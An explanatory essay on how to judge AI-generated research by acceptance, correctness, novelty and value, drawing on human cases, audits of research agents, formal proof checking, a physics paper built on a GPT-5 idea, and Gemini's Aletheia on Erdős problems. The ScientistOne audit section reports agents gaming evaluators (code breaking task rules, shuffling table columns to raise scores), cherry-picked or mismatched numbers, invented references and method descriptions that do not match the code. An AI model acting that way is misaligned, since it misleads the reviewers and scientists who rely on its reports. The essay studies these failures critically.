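# Judging the Scientific Quality of AI-Generated Research: Correctness, Acceptance and Value

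## Accepted, correct and valuable: what the words mean

AI-generated research is scientific work, usually a paper or a mathematical proof, that an AI system produces with little human help. Such systems now write papers that pass peer review, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Judging whether this work is good science involves several questions: whether its claims are true, whether they are new, how many people they matter to, and whether other scientists have accepted the work for publication. Acceptance is separate from the other three. Scientists confused these questions long before machines wrote papers, so the clearest examples come from human research.

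### From idea to citation

A paper begins as an idea, which its authors test by experiment, calculation or proof and then write up. Many authors post the manuscript as a preprint, a version that anyone can read on a public server before reviewers have judged it. They also submit it to a journal or conference, where an editor can reject it without outside review or send it to referees, researchers in the same field who report on its strengths and faults. This process is called peer review. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, referees score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, give an overall mark, and state how confident they are in their judgement. An editor or senior reviewer then decides whether to accept the paper. Once it is out, other authors can cite it, which means listing it among the works they rely on or argue with.

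Venues differ a good deal in strictness. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that in 2025 the main conference of ICLR, another machine learning conference, accepted 32% of submissions, while one of its workshops accepted 70%. The journal *Nature* accepted their own paper seven months after they submitted it.

A research agent is an AI system that plans studies, writes and runs code, and writes up the results with little human help. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce prose and code. Ordinary software passes the output of each step to the next. Lu and colleagues built a well-known example, the AI Scientist, for machine learning research, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. It generates research directions from a broad topic, each with a title, a reason for pursuing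 it and an experimental plan. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops any idea too close to existing work. It then writes code, runs the experiments, branches into variants, keeps the best of them and logs notes on the results. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, and searches for references to add over 20 rounds. A companion program, the Automated Reviewer, then generates five reviews and combines them into a verdict.

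The AI Scientist's builders still chose where to submit and selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places the system at level 2 on a scale from 0, where humans do everything, to 4, where routine research needs no human. At level 2, the AI executes and humans verify. A paper's correctness depends most on validating results and rejecting poor ones. According to the survey, current systems are much weaker at these steps than at searching, drafting and coding, where they are strong.

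### Five notions

Acceptance is a decision by a journal, conference or workshop to publish a paper after review. It has a date, and whether it happened is rarely in doubt.

A paper is citable if others can and do cite it, whether or not it is correct or valuable. A preprint can be citable without being accepted. A paper notorious for a mistake can also be citable, because critics cite the papers they attack.

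A paper is correct if its claims are true or well supported and it accurately reports what its authors (or their AI system) did. A paper that bases a true conclusion on experiments nobody ran is therefore not correct.

A result is novel if nobody knew or had published it when it was produced. It does not have to be surprising or hard to get.

Value is the difference a result makes to what others understand, decide or can do. Philosophers disagree about what that difference consists in, and value is the hardest of the five to measure.

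Acceptance and citability describe how other people treated a paper, and anyone can look them up. Correctness, novelty and value are properties of the work itself, and establishing them takes investigation, sometimes over many years. *AutoResearch AI* proposes judging research agents by criteria that partly overlap with these but don't include acceptance: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (a record of where each claim came from).

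### Four human cases

In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reporting that a strain of bacteria could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element found in all known life. Critics soon suspected that phosphate had contaminated the materials. Two papers in 2012 described failed attempts to repeat the finding, and the journal's editors wrote that the bacterium "cannot substitute arsenic for phosphorus to survive" (quoted in Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*). *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025, when it had 326 citations, including eight formal critiques, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). The editors alleged no misconduct. Most of the authors stand by their data and see a legitimate dispute over interpretation. Bruce Alberts,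 who edited *Science* when the critiques appeared, asks why, in that case, they never did the obvious experiments that could answer their critics. The record strongly suggests that the paper's main claim was wrong, even though the paper was accepted and often cited.

A result can also be true but of almost no value to anyone. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy gave the example that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers, palindromes aside, that are whole multiples of their own reversals: 8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089. Hardy called this an odd fact, fit for puzzle columns, and found the proof merely tiresome. He thought the result lacked any connection to other ideas. He was not judging it by practical use, since he thought the irrationality of √2 was just as useless to an engineer and still ranked it among theorems of the highest class. Some mathematicians have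 since been interested enough to write more than a dozen papers on such numbers, so opinions of a theorem's value can change even though the theorem remains true.

The economist George Akerlof had the opposite problem. In June 1967 he finished "The Market for 'Lemons'", which shows how the trade in used cars can shrink or even collapse when sellers know a car's faults and buyers do not. Akerlof (2003) recalls in *Writing the “The Market for ‘Lemons’”* that *The American Economic Review* and *The Review of Economic Studies* both rejected the paper as trivial. The *Journal of Political Economy* sent two careful referee reports arguing that it was incorrect. One objection was that if the paper were right, nobody could trade any goods, and economics would be different. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* then accepted it, and in 2001 Akerlof won a Nobel prize for it. A count of the rejections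 would not show that two journals had misjudged the paper's value and one its correctness.

Gans and Shepherd (1994) list well-known economics papers besides Akerlof's that journals rejected, including work by Gary Becker and by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes. Their list cannot show how often journals reject important papers, because it would miss any that every journal rejected and the author then abandoned.

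Bohr's atom is the odd one of the four, because here the theory was false in part and enormously fruitful. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron circling a nucleus, and allowed it only certain orbits, numbered *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with energy −13.6/*n*² electronvolts. When the electron drops from orbit *n* to a lower orbit *m*, the atom gives off light with the energy

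13.6 × (1/*m*² − 1/*n*²) electronvolts.

An electron that drops from orbit 3 to orbit 2 releases 1.89 electronvolts, which is the energy of the red line in the light of glowing hydrogen. Kragh and Nielsen note in *Spreading the gospel* (2011) that nobody had been able to explain hydrogen's lines before.

Other parts of the theory failed. Bohr's rule gives the electron in orbit *n* an angular momentum, or amount of rotation, of *n* units. Bucher (2008), in *Rise and premature fall of the old quantum theory*, points out that quantum mechanics later put the maximum at *n* − 1, so the correct figure for hydrogen's lowest state is zero. Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, reports that Bohr gave up his flat rings of electrons by about 1920 and that the orbits had been abandoned too by 1925. Yet the theory also implied that a heavier nucleus would shift the spectral lines very slightly,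 and in 1932 that prediction directly guided Harold Urey and his colleagues to deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A reader has to judge the claims in Bohr's 1913 work separately, because a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" would be useless for a theory with the right formula for the spectral lines and the wrong picture of the atom.

### Whether the paper is good, and whether its producer is

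The terms "accepted", "correct" and "valuable" apply here to papers. Whether the system that produced a paper is a capable scientist is a separate question, though people often answer it with evidence about the paper alone. This is tolerable for human authors because a researcher who spends half a year on one study cannot produce a hundred and publish only the best. Each paper is therefore a fair, if small, sample of what that person can do.

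Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of producing a sound paper on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one sound paper in 100 runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A reader who sees only that paper cannot tell this agent from one that succeeds every time. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know how many attempts were made, who selected the paper and how. If a human expert read all 100 papers and found the sound one, much of the scientific judgement was the expert's.

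Of three AI Scientist manuscripts submitted to a workshop, one passed review. Lu and colleagues argue that without their filtering, the system would have produced the same papers in the same form, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is a fair reply to anyone who doubts that the system wrote the paper, but it helps little in judging the system's ability, because one would also want to know how many papers were discarded and how good they were. A bad paper is also weak evidence against its producer, since an able scientist or system can write one.

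### Proxies, and what effort used to show

A proxy is something easy to count, such as acceptances or citations, that people use in place of what they want to know. Proxies are unavoidable. A hiring committee with 200 applicants, for example, cannot check every proof. The usual warning about proxies is that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. As long as nobody chases citations, they reflect usefulness at least loosely. Once jobs depend on them, authors have a reason to collect them in whatever way is easiest, which may have nothing to do with being useful.

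In AI-generated research, a proxy for quality can fail even if nobody is optimizing for it. Akerlof's work helps explain why. His idea grew out of the question of whether schooling makes people more productive or acts as an "egg-grader" that sorts the able from the less able. A sign of quality can sort people only if it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality. Referees depend on such signs because, like buyers of used cars, they cannot see everything, and they rarely rerun the experiments. Clear, exact prose and a complete set of experiments used to take months of work by someone who understood the subject, so they were evidence of care and competence that a referee could not observe directly.

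Producing a passable paper now takes far less time and money. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the builders of The AI Scientist, estimates that the system produced one in 15 hours for about $140. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in the same article, thinks a graduate student might need a full semester for a first accepted workshop paper. The finished manuscripts may look much alike, but a reader would be wrong to infer months of thought from the AI's version.

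Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether polished prose still indicates quality. They sorted 2.1 million preprints from three servers by whether the abstract showed statistical traces of a language model, and scored the complexity of the writing from sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without traces of a model, but a worse chance among papers with them. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

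Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge some of the study's limits. Their detector works from abstracts and misses text that people have edited heavily. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and researchers with thin results may rely on a model more. The study also measures quality by acceptance, which is itself a proxy. It therefore shows that the writing no longer predicts acceptance as it once did, but not how either relates to whether the papers are correct. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer judge by the writing may fall back on an author's reputation and institution, which for a machine-written paper are those of whoever submitted it.

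*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in scientific writing began before language models and continued much as before. In computer science, the share of papers with a section on experiments rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that follow a standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19%, with no break when the models arrived. Human authors were already converging on the kind of template that the AI Scientist fills in, so a complete-looking paper may have been getting less useful for telling authors apart for years. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how papers look but did not test whether the look still predicts quality, so their finding is still compatible with the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues report.

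## Correctness: whether the claims hold

If referees can no longer learn much from polished writing, someone has to check the claims themselves, and some parts of a claim are far easier to check than others. Suppose researchers write a computing paper claiming that their new method cuts costs by 5% compared with a method from an earlier paper, which they cite. A program can check in seconds whether the earlier paper exists. If the researchers share the log, the file in which the software recorded its results as it ran, someone can compare the 5% with it in minutes. A programmer can read the code to see whether it does what the text describes, and a statistician can test whether 5% is more than the runs vary by chance. Another team can repeat the experiment on new data, but even if they find the same saving, the researchers may be wrong about its cause.

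A paper can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, its numbers may match the log even though the experiment was badly designed, or it may cite an invented reference for a true claim.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some results are hard to find and easy to check. One example, from October 2026, concerns elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's encrypted traffic. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted a set of these curves in 2000. Each curve comes from a "seed", a string of 160 bits that a program scrambles to get one of the curve's coefficients. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats the best explanation then available, that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise",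 though nobody ever found the phrase.

An employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked an internal model where the seeds came from. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model found the answer in less than half an hour. It set aside the joke and tried the ordinary random number generators of the 1990s, in 34 combinations. In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48 and would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. The seeds of the most widely used curves had fewer traces, so the model rebuilt the generator's internal state using lattice reduction, a technique that can recover hidden whole numbers from partial information. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting values, which were all clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

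Valsorda (2026), a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the solution three years earlier, confirmed the answer in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the procedure. Anyone who can program can do the same. The generator starts with 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 in seconds since the start of 1970. The 1,842nd 20-byte string of its output is the published seed of P-256, one of the most used curves.

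This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and the seeds of the main curves all appear within the first 2¹³ strings after a start, so the procedure could have produced about 2³⁹ different seeds out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible ones. The probability that an unrelated seed would be among them is about 1 in 2¹²¹. Readers can accept this without trusting Anthropic, the model or a referee.

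Showing that the curves have no backdoor takes a further argument. Two cryptographers had described how the NSA might have rigged a curve if it could choose from about 2⁷⁰ seeds, or 70 bits of freedom. Valsorda calculates that the agency would have had barely 30 bits, even if it could choose any starting second and any of the first 16 usable curves after it. He considers that method of rigging completely ruled out. He found no good explanation, however, for why the procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Infobae adds that Anthropic's team could not explain the seed of one other curve, or how the NSA chose the base points, a separate ingredient, for four of the main curves.

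### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians can get a similar guarantee for proofs. In Lean, a program called a proof assistant, a person or a language model writes definitions, a theorem and its proof in a language precise enough for a machine to check. A small core program called the kernel then checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step does not follow, so the ideas can come from an unreliable source. This is called formal verification. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), acceptance by the kernel establishes that the exact statement follows from the stated axioms and the library of earlier results.

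The statement may still not mean what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write in Lean that for every number *N* there are primes *p* < *q*, both larger than *N*, with (*p* + 2) − *q* = 0. In ordinary arithmetic this is equivalent to the conjecture, but when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it returns 0 if the answer would be negative. So 9 − 23 = 0, the primes 7 and 23 count as twins, and the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

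A mathematician who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. They should also check the list of axioms, since an author who adds the desired conclusion as an axiom can prove it in one line.

Experts translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language by hand before Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned a silver-medal score on them. Language models now do some of this translation. Jiang and colleagues warn that a machine translation can compile, and even have a proof, but still change the meaning of the original. Other models can score how well a translation fits. Jiang and colleagues think these scores may reduce human review, but do not prove that the two statements mean the same thing.

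### Auditing papers against their code

Most empirical papers have no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof, but an auditor with the code and logs can still check many of their claims. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five research agents. The agents were their own system, also called ScientistOne, and four built by others, including version 2 of the AI Scientist. All five ran on Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent wrote three papers on each of five tasks. The tasks were problems in computer systems, such as moving data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible, and each had a program, called an evaluator, that scored the agents' solutions.

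The auditors checked whether rerunning each paper's submitted code reproduced the reported score, whether the references existed, and whether the method section described what the code does. They also checked whether the code broke the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the way the evaluator computes scores. They left one task out of the score check because its scores depend on the hardware. Separately, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer graded the papers from 1 to 4 on several qualities.

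| Agent | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | Invented references | Text matches code | Clarity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
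| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Every agent scored highest on clarity and lowest, or close to lowest, on soundness. The reviewer was a Gemini model, so these scores are weaker evidence than the reruns, but they fit what the auditors found in the files.

One AI Scientist paper reported a score of 25.39 that came from a side experiment, while the submitted code scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues found four such mismatches and call them cherry-picking. In one of them, however, the reported number was worse than the correct one, which suggests that the model writing the paper sometimes mixed up runs by accident. A DeepScientist paper maximized a metric that should be minimized, so the worst result looked like the best. AI-Researcher produced a program that was supposed to arrange a data table efficiently but instead shuffled values between columns, which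 corrupted the table and raised the score.

Some of the failures in the table have innocent explanations. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed on rerunning because helper files were missing, and its three references counted as invented all cite the same real paper under a wrong title. The AI Scientist was built for a different kind of task, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on the match between text and code. The audit also misses some failures. Language models judged those two questions by majority vote, and when a DeepScientist program used the column trick, only two of five judges objected, so it counts as clean.

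The builders of the winning system made this comparison and designed the audit around the faults their system was meant to avoid. They also write that all the agents matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but by their own figures, three of the five agents did worse than the experts on the cloud task. AI-Researcher's best solution cost 734, against 626 for the human one.

### How ScientistOne checks its own claims

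ScientistOne's good record comes mostly from how it writes its papers. Before drafting a paper, it produces a summary that tags every factual claim with its evidence: a line in the log, an entry in the score file, a reference, or the result of an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of the method to measure its contribution). Ordinary code then checks that the evidence exists and that the headline score matches the one the evaluator recorded. A language model checks for contradictions, exaggeration and missing comparisons, and another step removes or softens unsupported claims. The system repeats these checks and revisions until the summary stops improving, then writes the paper section by section.

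A model can reintroduce errors when it paraphrases, so a component called the Claim Verifier checks the finished draft. It compares numbers with the evaluator's logs and statements about methods with the experimental logs. A language model judges whether the abstract of each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. The system then rewrites or deletes sentences that fail these checks. In the 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98%) to a log entry. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the memory size of a graphics card.

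The verifier counts two numbers as matching if they are within 5% of each other. That is generous in a field where a 5% improvement can be a paper's main result. The verifier also has trouble with words such as "near-optimal", which can't be disproved by a log entry. One ScientistOne paper passed the check despite describing its method as "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

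Checking that references exist catches invented papers but misses real papers cited for unrelated claims. Turner's *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) describes a deliberately absurd manuscript about learning how proteins fold from gene activity data, which contain no information about folding. All 35 references were real papers, but none was relevant to the sentence that cited it. The audit's reference check would have passed all 35. The Claim Verifier would have had a better chance of catching the mismatches because it reads abstracts.

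ScientistOne's papers still averaged only 2.3 out of 4 for soundness. Across all five agents, the AI reviewer most often complained that the papers did not compare their methods with published ones and that the experiments measured a stand-in for performance instead of testing a complete system. An experiment can fail to support a paper's conclusion even when every number in the paper matches its log.

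Other faults are invisible in the finished text. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested two research agents for four of them: picking convenient benchmarks, data leakage, misusing metrics, and choosing the best result after seeing the test scores. Data leakage means that information from the test data gets into the training, so the score overstates how well the method would do on new data. The researchers found several of these faults, some worse than others. Auditing with the logs and code caught them far more effectively than auditing the paper alone, which may not show, for example, that the reported result was the best of ten runs.

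### Testing many ideas cheaply

An honest, well-run experiment can still mislead by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, so if an effect does not exist, they will still "find" it one time in 20. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis showed in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) that the share of reported effects that are real depends heavily on which hypotheses people choose to test.

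Let *R* be the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one. A test detects a real effect with probability 1 − β, called its power, and raises a false alarm with probability α. So for every false hypothesis tested there are, on average, (1 − β)*R* true positive findings and α false ones. The share of positive findings that are true is

(1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α).

Suppose a field tests 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones (*R* = 0.1), with a power of 0.8 and α = 0.05. It gets 80 true positives and 50 false positives, so 62% of its positive findings are true. If it instead tests only 10 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones (*R* = 0.01), it gets 8 true positives and still gets 50 false positives, so only 14% of its positive findings are true.

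People who spend half a year on a study have a strong reason to choose an idea that might work. If a study takes little time and money, unlikely ideas can be worth testing too. Suppose an agent joins the first field and tests another 100 true hypotheses and 10,000 false ones. The number of real discoveries doubles to 160, but false alarms rise from 50 to 550. The share of positive findings that are true therefore falls from about 62% to about 23%.

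Selective reporting makes this worse. If an agent analyses its data in ten independent ways and reports whichever gives a significant result, the risk of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, instead of 5%. With *R* = 0.1, at most 20% of the findings would then be true, even if the agent never missed a real effect.

None of this proves that AI findings are less reliable than human findings. An agent that is good at choosing hypotheses would have a high *R*, and *R* is hard to measure for anyone. Experiments that are easy to run also make the remedies easier to apply. With *R* = 0.01, a stricter threshold of α = 0.005 brings the share of true findings back up to 62%, if the studies are large enough to keep their power. Repeating each positive test once on new data, at the old threshold, would leave about 6.4 of the 8 real discoveries and 2.5 of the 50 false alarms, so 72% of the remaining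 findings would be true. This requires new data, which is easy to get for a simulation but may be very hard to get for a clinical trial.

Human research sets a lower standard than one might expect. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, and only 36% of the significant findings were significant again. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 (62%) held up. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) obtained valid repeats of 47 biomedical experiments from Brazilian laboratories, with success rates of 15% to 45% depending on how success was defined. A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, because the second team may have worked under different conditions or had bad luck.

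These rates are not comparable with the scores in the ScientistOne audit, because Meng and colleagues reran the same code on the same task, which is a much easier test than collecting new data. A fair comparison would require independent teams to repeat a random sample of the agents' findings with new data.

### The physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

A paper in theoretical physics may have no data to collect again and no proof that Lean could check. Experts have to follow the argument and decide whether it works, and they may disagree. In 2025 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published such a paper in *Physics Letters B*. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu says that the paper's main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5, and he thinks it is the first research article in theoretical physics for which this is true.

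In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that governs how a system changes is linear, meaning that it does not depend on the system's state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version, in which it does. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that Weinberg's version would let people send signals faster than light. In 2021 David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed a new nonlinear version meant to avoid this problem.

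Hsu asked several models about his earlier paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics, and GPT-5 suggested approaching the subject through Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger's formulation of quantum field theory. This formulation divides spacetime into slices, each a snapshot of all space, and moves a slice forward a little at one point at a time. Relativity has no preferred way of slicing, so if two points are too far apart for light to travel between them in time, the order in which they move forward must not matter. A nonlinear theory can therefore be tested by calculating both orders and checking whether the results agree. Hsu had one model generate each step and another check it, using GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max to do calculations, find errors and write the text. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) concludes that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics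 lead to violations of the condition that the order must not matter.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first objected that Gisin and Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. He did not dispute the mathematics. On 7 December 2025 he added a more serious objection to his blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop*, and two days later he set it out in a technical note, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025). He argues that GPT-5's test detects nonlocal theories, in which what happens at one place depends directly on conditions somewhere else, instead of nonlinear ones. A linear theory fails the test if it is nonlocal, and Weinberg's nonlinear theory passes because it is local.

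In his example, Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles. The two spins are always opposite, but neither has a definite direction yet. Bob's particle obeys a nonlinear law with a term proportional to its average spin, which is zero at first, so the term has no effect. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, Bob's points down. Its average spin is now −1, and the extra term takes effect immediately, however far away Bob is. This problem arises from entanglement and measurement together, and GPT-5's test doesn't account for either.

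Hsu had noticed that Weinberg's kind of theory passes the basic test, but he argued that it still fails because nonlinear time evolution would destroy microcausality, the rule that operations too far apart for light to travel between them do not affect each other. The paper's general conclusion depends on this step, and three physicists reject or doubt it. Oppenheim calls it unwarranted. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, finds the argument inconclusive and suspects that microcausality survives. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, offers a short proof that microcausality does survive and concludes that Hsu's central claim is incorrect.

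In the comments under Oppenheim's post, Hsu asked whether Oppenheim thought that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory escapes the old result, as Hsu understood the two to believe. The theory fails the new test, so Hsu suggested that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He said he might agree that the old results make nonlinear quantum mechanics very hard to get right, but he still thought the question worth a closer look in field theory. Oppenheim writes in his note that the old result also covers Kaplan and Rajendran's theory. Kajuri, who is more sympathetic to Hsu, thinks a test that catches their theory could be useful, because the theory's nonlocality is well hidden and not obviously a fault.

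Kajuri instead questions whether the equation Hsu starts from is well defined, because Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed in 1999 that in more than two dimensions one cannot in general carry a quantum field from one arbitrary slice to another in the standard way. Hsu answered that their result concerns the accumulated change between distant slices, whereas his condition concerns tiny steps, which could fail independently.

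The critics also disagree with each other. Oppenheim thinks Weinberg's local theory conflicts with relativity, so a test that passes it is a bad test. Diósi thinks the theory should pass, because its equation respects relativity and faster-than-light signals appear only once a measurement collapses the quantum state. But both reject Hsu's reason for saying that the local theory fails. The paper's general conclusion is therefore probably wrong, though the derivation of the test and the result about Kaplan and Rajendran's theory may hold up.

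Hsu's method relied on models to catch other models' errors, which did not work here. Oppenheim gave the published paper to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models of late 2025, and none of them found the flaw until he pointed them towards it. Agreement among several models is weak evidence if they tend to miss the same errors. In *vibe physics*, Schwartz, a Harvard specialist in quantum field theory, reports that he needed his expertise to judge whether Claude's work on his own project was accurate.

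A paper should also be accurate about how its authors did the work. Oppenheim praises Hsu for being open about GPT-5's role, which Hsu described in a companion article. But a commenter on Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* pointed out that the journal article mentions only minor uses of AI in its acknowledgements and does not say where the main idea came from.

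## Novelty: whether the result was already known

Oppenheim's first objection to Hsu's paper was that two physicists had answered its question 35 years earlier. This objection would matter even if the paper were entirely correct.

A result is not novel if someone already knew it, even if they had not published it. A biologist could therefore dispute the novelty of a CRISPR-like discovery by Anthropic's agents in 2026 by pointing to a Copenhagen team's unpublished work. Deciding what counts as already knowing a result is harder. Every theorem follows from accepted axioms, so if people knew everything that follows from what they know, no theorem would be new. A sensible rule is to treat a result as already known if a specialist who had the earlier work could reach it with almost no effort, though specialists will disagree about how little effort that is.

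### Four meanings of "new"

People who call an AI result new may mean any of four things. The result may be new to the system, meaning that it was not in its training data and the system did not look it up. It may be new to the experts who read it. It may be absent from the literature in every field and language. Or it may differ from earlier work in substance, not only in wording.

A schoolchild who works out Pythagoras' theorem unaided has a result that is new only to her. When a language model paraphrases an obscure thesis, the idea may be new to every expert who reads it, even though the model took it from the thesis. Plagiarism software would probably miss the copying, because it mostly compares words, and a proposal can copy an earlier method step by step without repeating a sentence.

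A result that is new to the AI system that produced it is evidence about the system's ability. The result is new to science only if it is absent from the literature and differs in substance from published results, which is much harder to establish.

### A search can refute novelty but never prove it

Finding a result in one earlier paper shows that it is not new, but no search can prove that a result is new. It may already appear somewhere nobody looked, such as a blog post or a remark in a paper on another subject. Claims of novelty are therefore always provisional, and how much to trust them depends on who searched and how thoroughly.

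The problems of Paul Erdős are the best-documented example. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in scattered places. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to tell which had been solved and which had merely been forgotten, and in 2023 he began to collect them on a website (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that an "open" listing on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. On 31 October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were listed as open.

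When a little-known problem is listed as open, that is weak evidence that it is unsolved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that were already answered when Erdős posed them. Problem 333 follows at once from a theorem that Erdős had already published with a co-author. Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Similarly, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI systems, dropped a group theory question on a second review because the answer was already in the literature.

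### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

Feng and colleagues ran into this difficulty on a large scale with their research agent, Aletheia, which uses Google DeepMind's Gemini models. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that one part of the agent writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team gave Aletheia the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

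Aletheia returned 212 answers that its own checker marked as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were mathematically correct but did not answer the question Erdős intended, usually because Aletheia had taken a technical term in the wrong sense. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended questions.

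| What Aletheia did | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the whole problem, apparently for the first time | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Solved part of the problem, apparently for the first time | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| Found a solution that people later discovered in earlier work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Pointed to a solution in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

Four of the 13 results seemed to be new and nine were already known. Some accounts still give the earlier split of five and eight. Feng and colleagues revised it on 5 February 2026, after Wouter van Doorn noticed that the argument for problem 935 matched one he had posted in November on a different problem's page.

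Problem 397 shows how much easier it can be to check a result than to check its novelty. Write C(*m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether two products of such numbers, all with different *m*, can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia's answer was no, because for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards

C(*k*) × C(2*k* − 2) × C(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = C(*k* − 1) × C(2*k*) × C(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1).

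For *k* = 3 this gives C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). Since C(*x*) is always 2(2*x* − 1)/*x* times C(*x* − 1), C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and the two sides agree because 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 = 6 × 924. The same formula proves the general case in a few lines. Two other AI systems, working together, later found the same counterexample. It emerged only afterwards that almost the same question had been in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that someone on a problem-solving forum had called it "too easy".

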